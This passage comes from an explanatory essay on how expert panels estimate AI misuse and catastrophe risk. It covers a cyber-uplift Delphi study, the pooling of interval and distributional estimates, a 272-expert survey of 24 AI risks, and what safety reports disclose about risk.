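The mean after discussion was 48%, but none of the five people gave an estimate close to that. Group A thought that solving such tasks would be a major advantage for criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that real malware development was much messier than isolated puzzles. Discussion narrowed the differences within each group and widened the gap between the groups. With two people from Group A and three from Group B, the mean would have been about 43%, so the result partly depends on who attended.

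Discussion revealed at least one apparent misunderstanding. One expert put the probability at 75% for the easiest task and then revised it to 30%. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task, because the tasks became steadily harder.

Each expert gave a single probability, so the published intervals reflect disagreement between experts but not how unsure each one was. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert instead gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Letting people choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce the overprecision common in interval forecasts.

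Pooling experts' estimates has to account for their stated confidence. If one expert is 90% sure of a range from 20% to 40% and another is only 50% sure of the same range, the second expert's 90% range would run from about 6% to 54%, assuming a bell curve. The format is also laborious, since a single ransomware scenario with ten factors and five capability levels would require 50 sets of estimates and reasons from each expert. The researchers therefore skipped factors that already had a probability of at least 85%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general approach, also pools the second-round estimates without requiring consensus.

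### Probabilities from a large panel

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected distributional responses from 272 experts. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. In two further rounds, the experts saw the panel's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks, and the researchers averaged their distributions.

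If organizations and governments carried on as before, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). For false information it was 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%), so the true average may be below 10%. With practical safeguards, five risks remained at 11% or 12%. If their intervals are similarly wide, these averages can't be clearly distinguished from 10% either.

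The confidence intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed, and they disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. If nine experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 2% and one puts it at 92%, the mean is 11% and the median is 2%. The choice of pooling rule then determines whether the risk exceeds a threshold between those two values.

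The definition of the top level also matters. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already caused more damage than that. The "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell between the two levels. They acknowledge that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line. They call that line a descriptive reference, but also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks.

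The number of levels may also have influenced the answers. An expert who has no idea and spreads the points evenly over five levels gives a catastrophe 20%, and in forecasting experiments people put probability into bins they had considered impossible. There is no evidence that these experts did this, but giving a random half of the panel a form with more levels below "catastrophic" could have tested for this effect. Saeri and colleagues also note that their participants were AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

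Language models may take over some of this work. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) studies panels of models and cites earlier research in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's and had a positive bias. Such a panel would need the same checks for scale effects and strictness as any other automated judge.

### What published reports disclose

Safety reports often don't estimate risk. Murray and colleagues examined the system card for o1, OpenAI's 2024 model, and found many measurements of its biology capabilities but no estimate of the real-world risk they implied. Readers could see that o1 had a higher risk rating than its predecessor, but not how likely its assessors thought it was to contribute to harm, or how much they disagreed.

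The expert studies disclose much more. Saeri and colleagues published their data, and Murray and colleagues printed individual estimates and the reasons for them, so readers can see the split behind the 48%. An audit that uses yes-or-no labels could match this by reporting the exact question and options, the number of raters per output, the cutoff, and the share of outputs for which raters found both answers reasonable. Gondara and colleagues ask anyone who uses an automated judge to report similar details, including how often its scores tie and how large its position bias is. In the example with the 10% limit, a report that gave only "8% harmful" would leave out the 15% of outputs on which the verdict depends.
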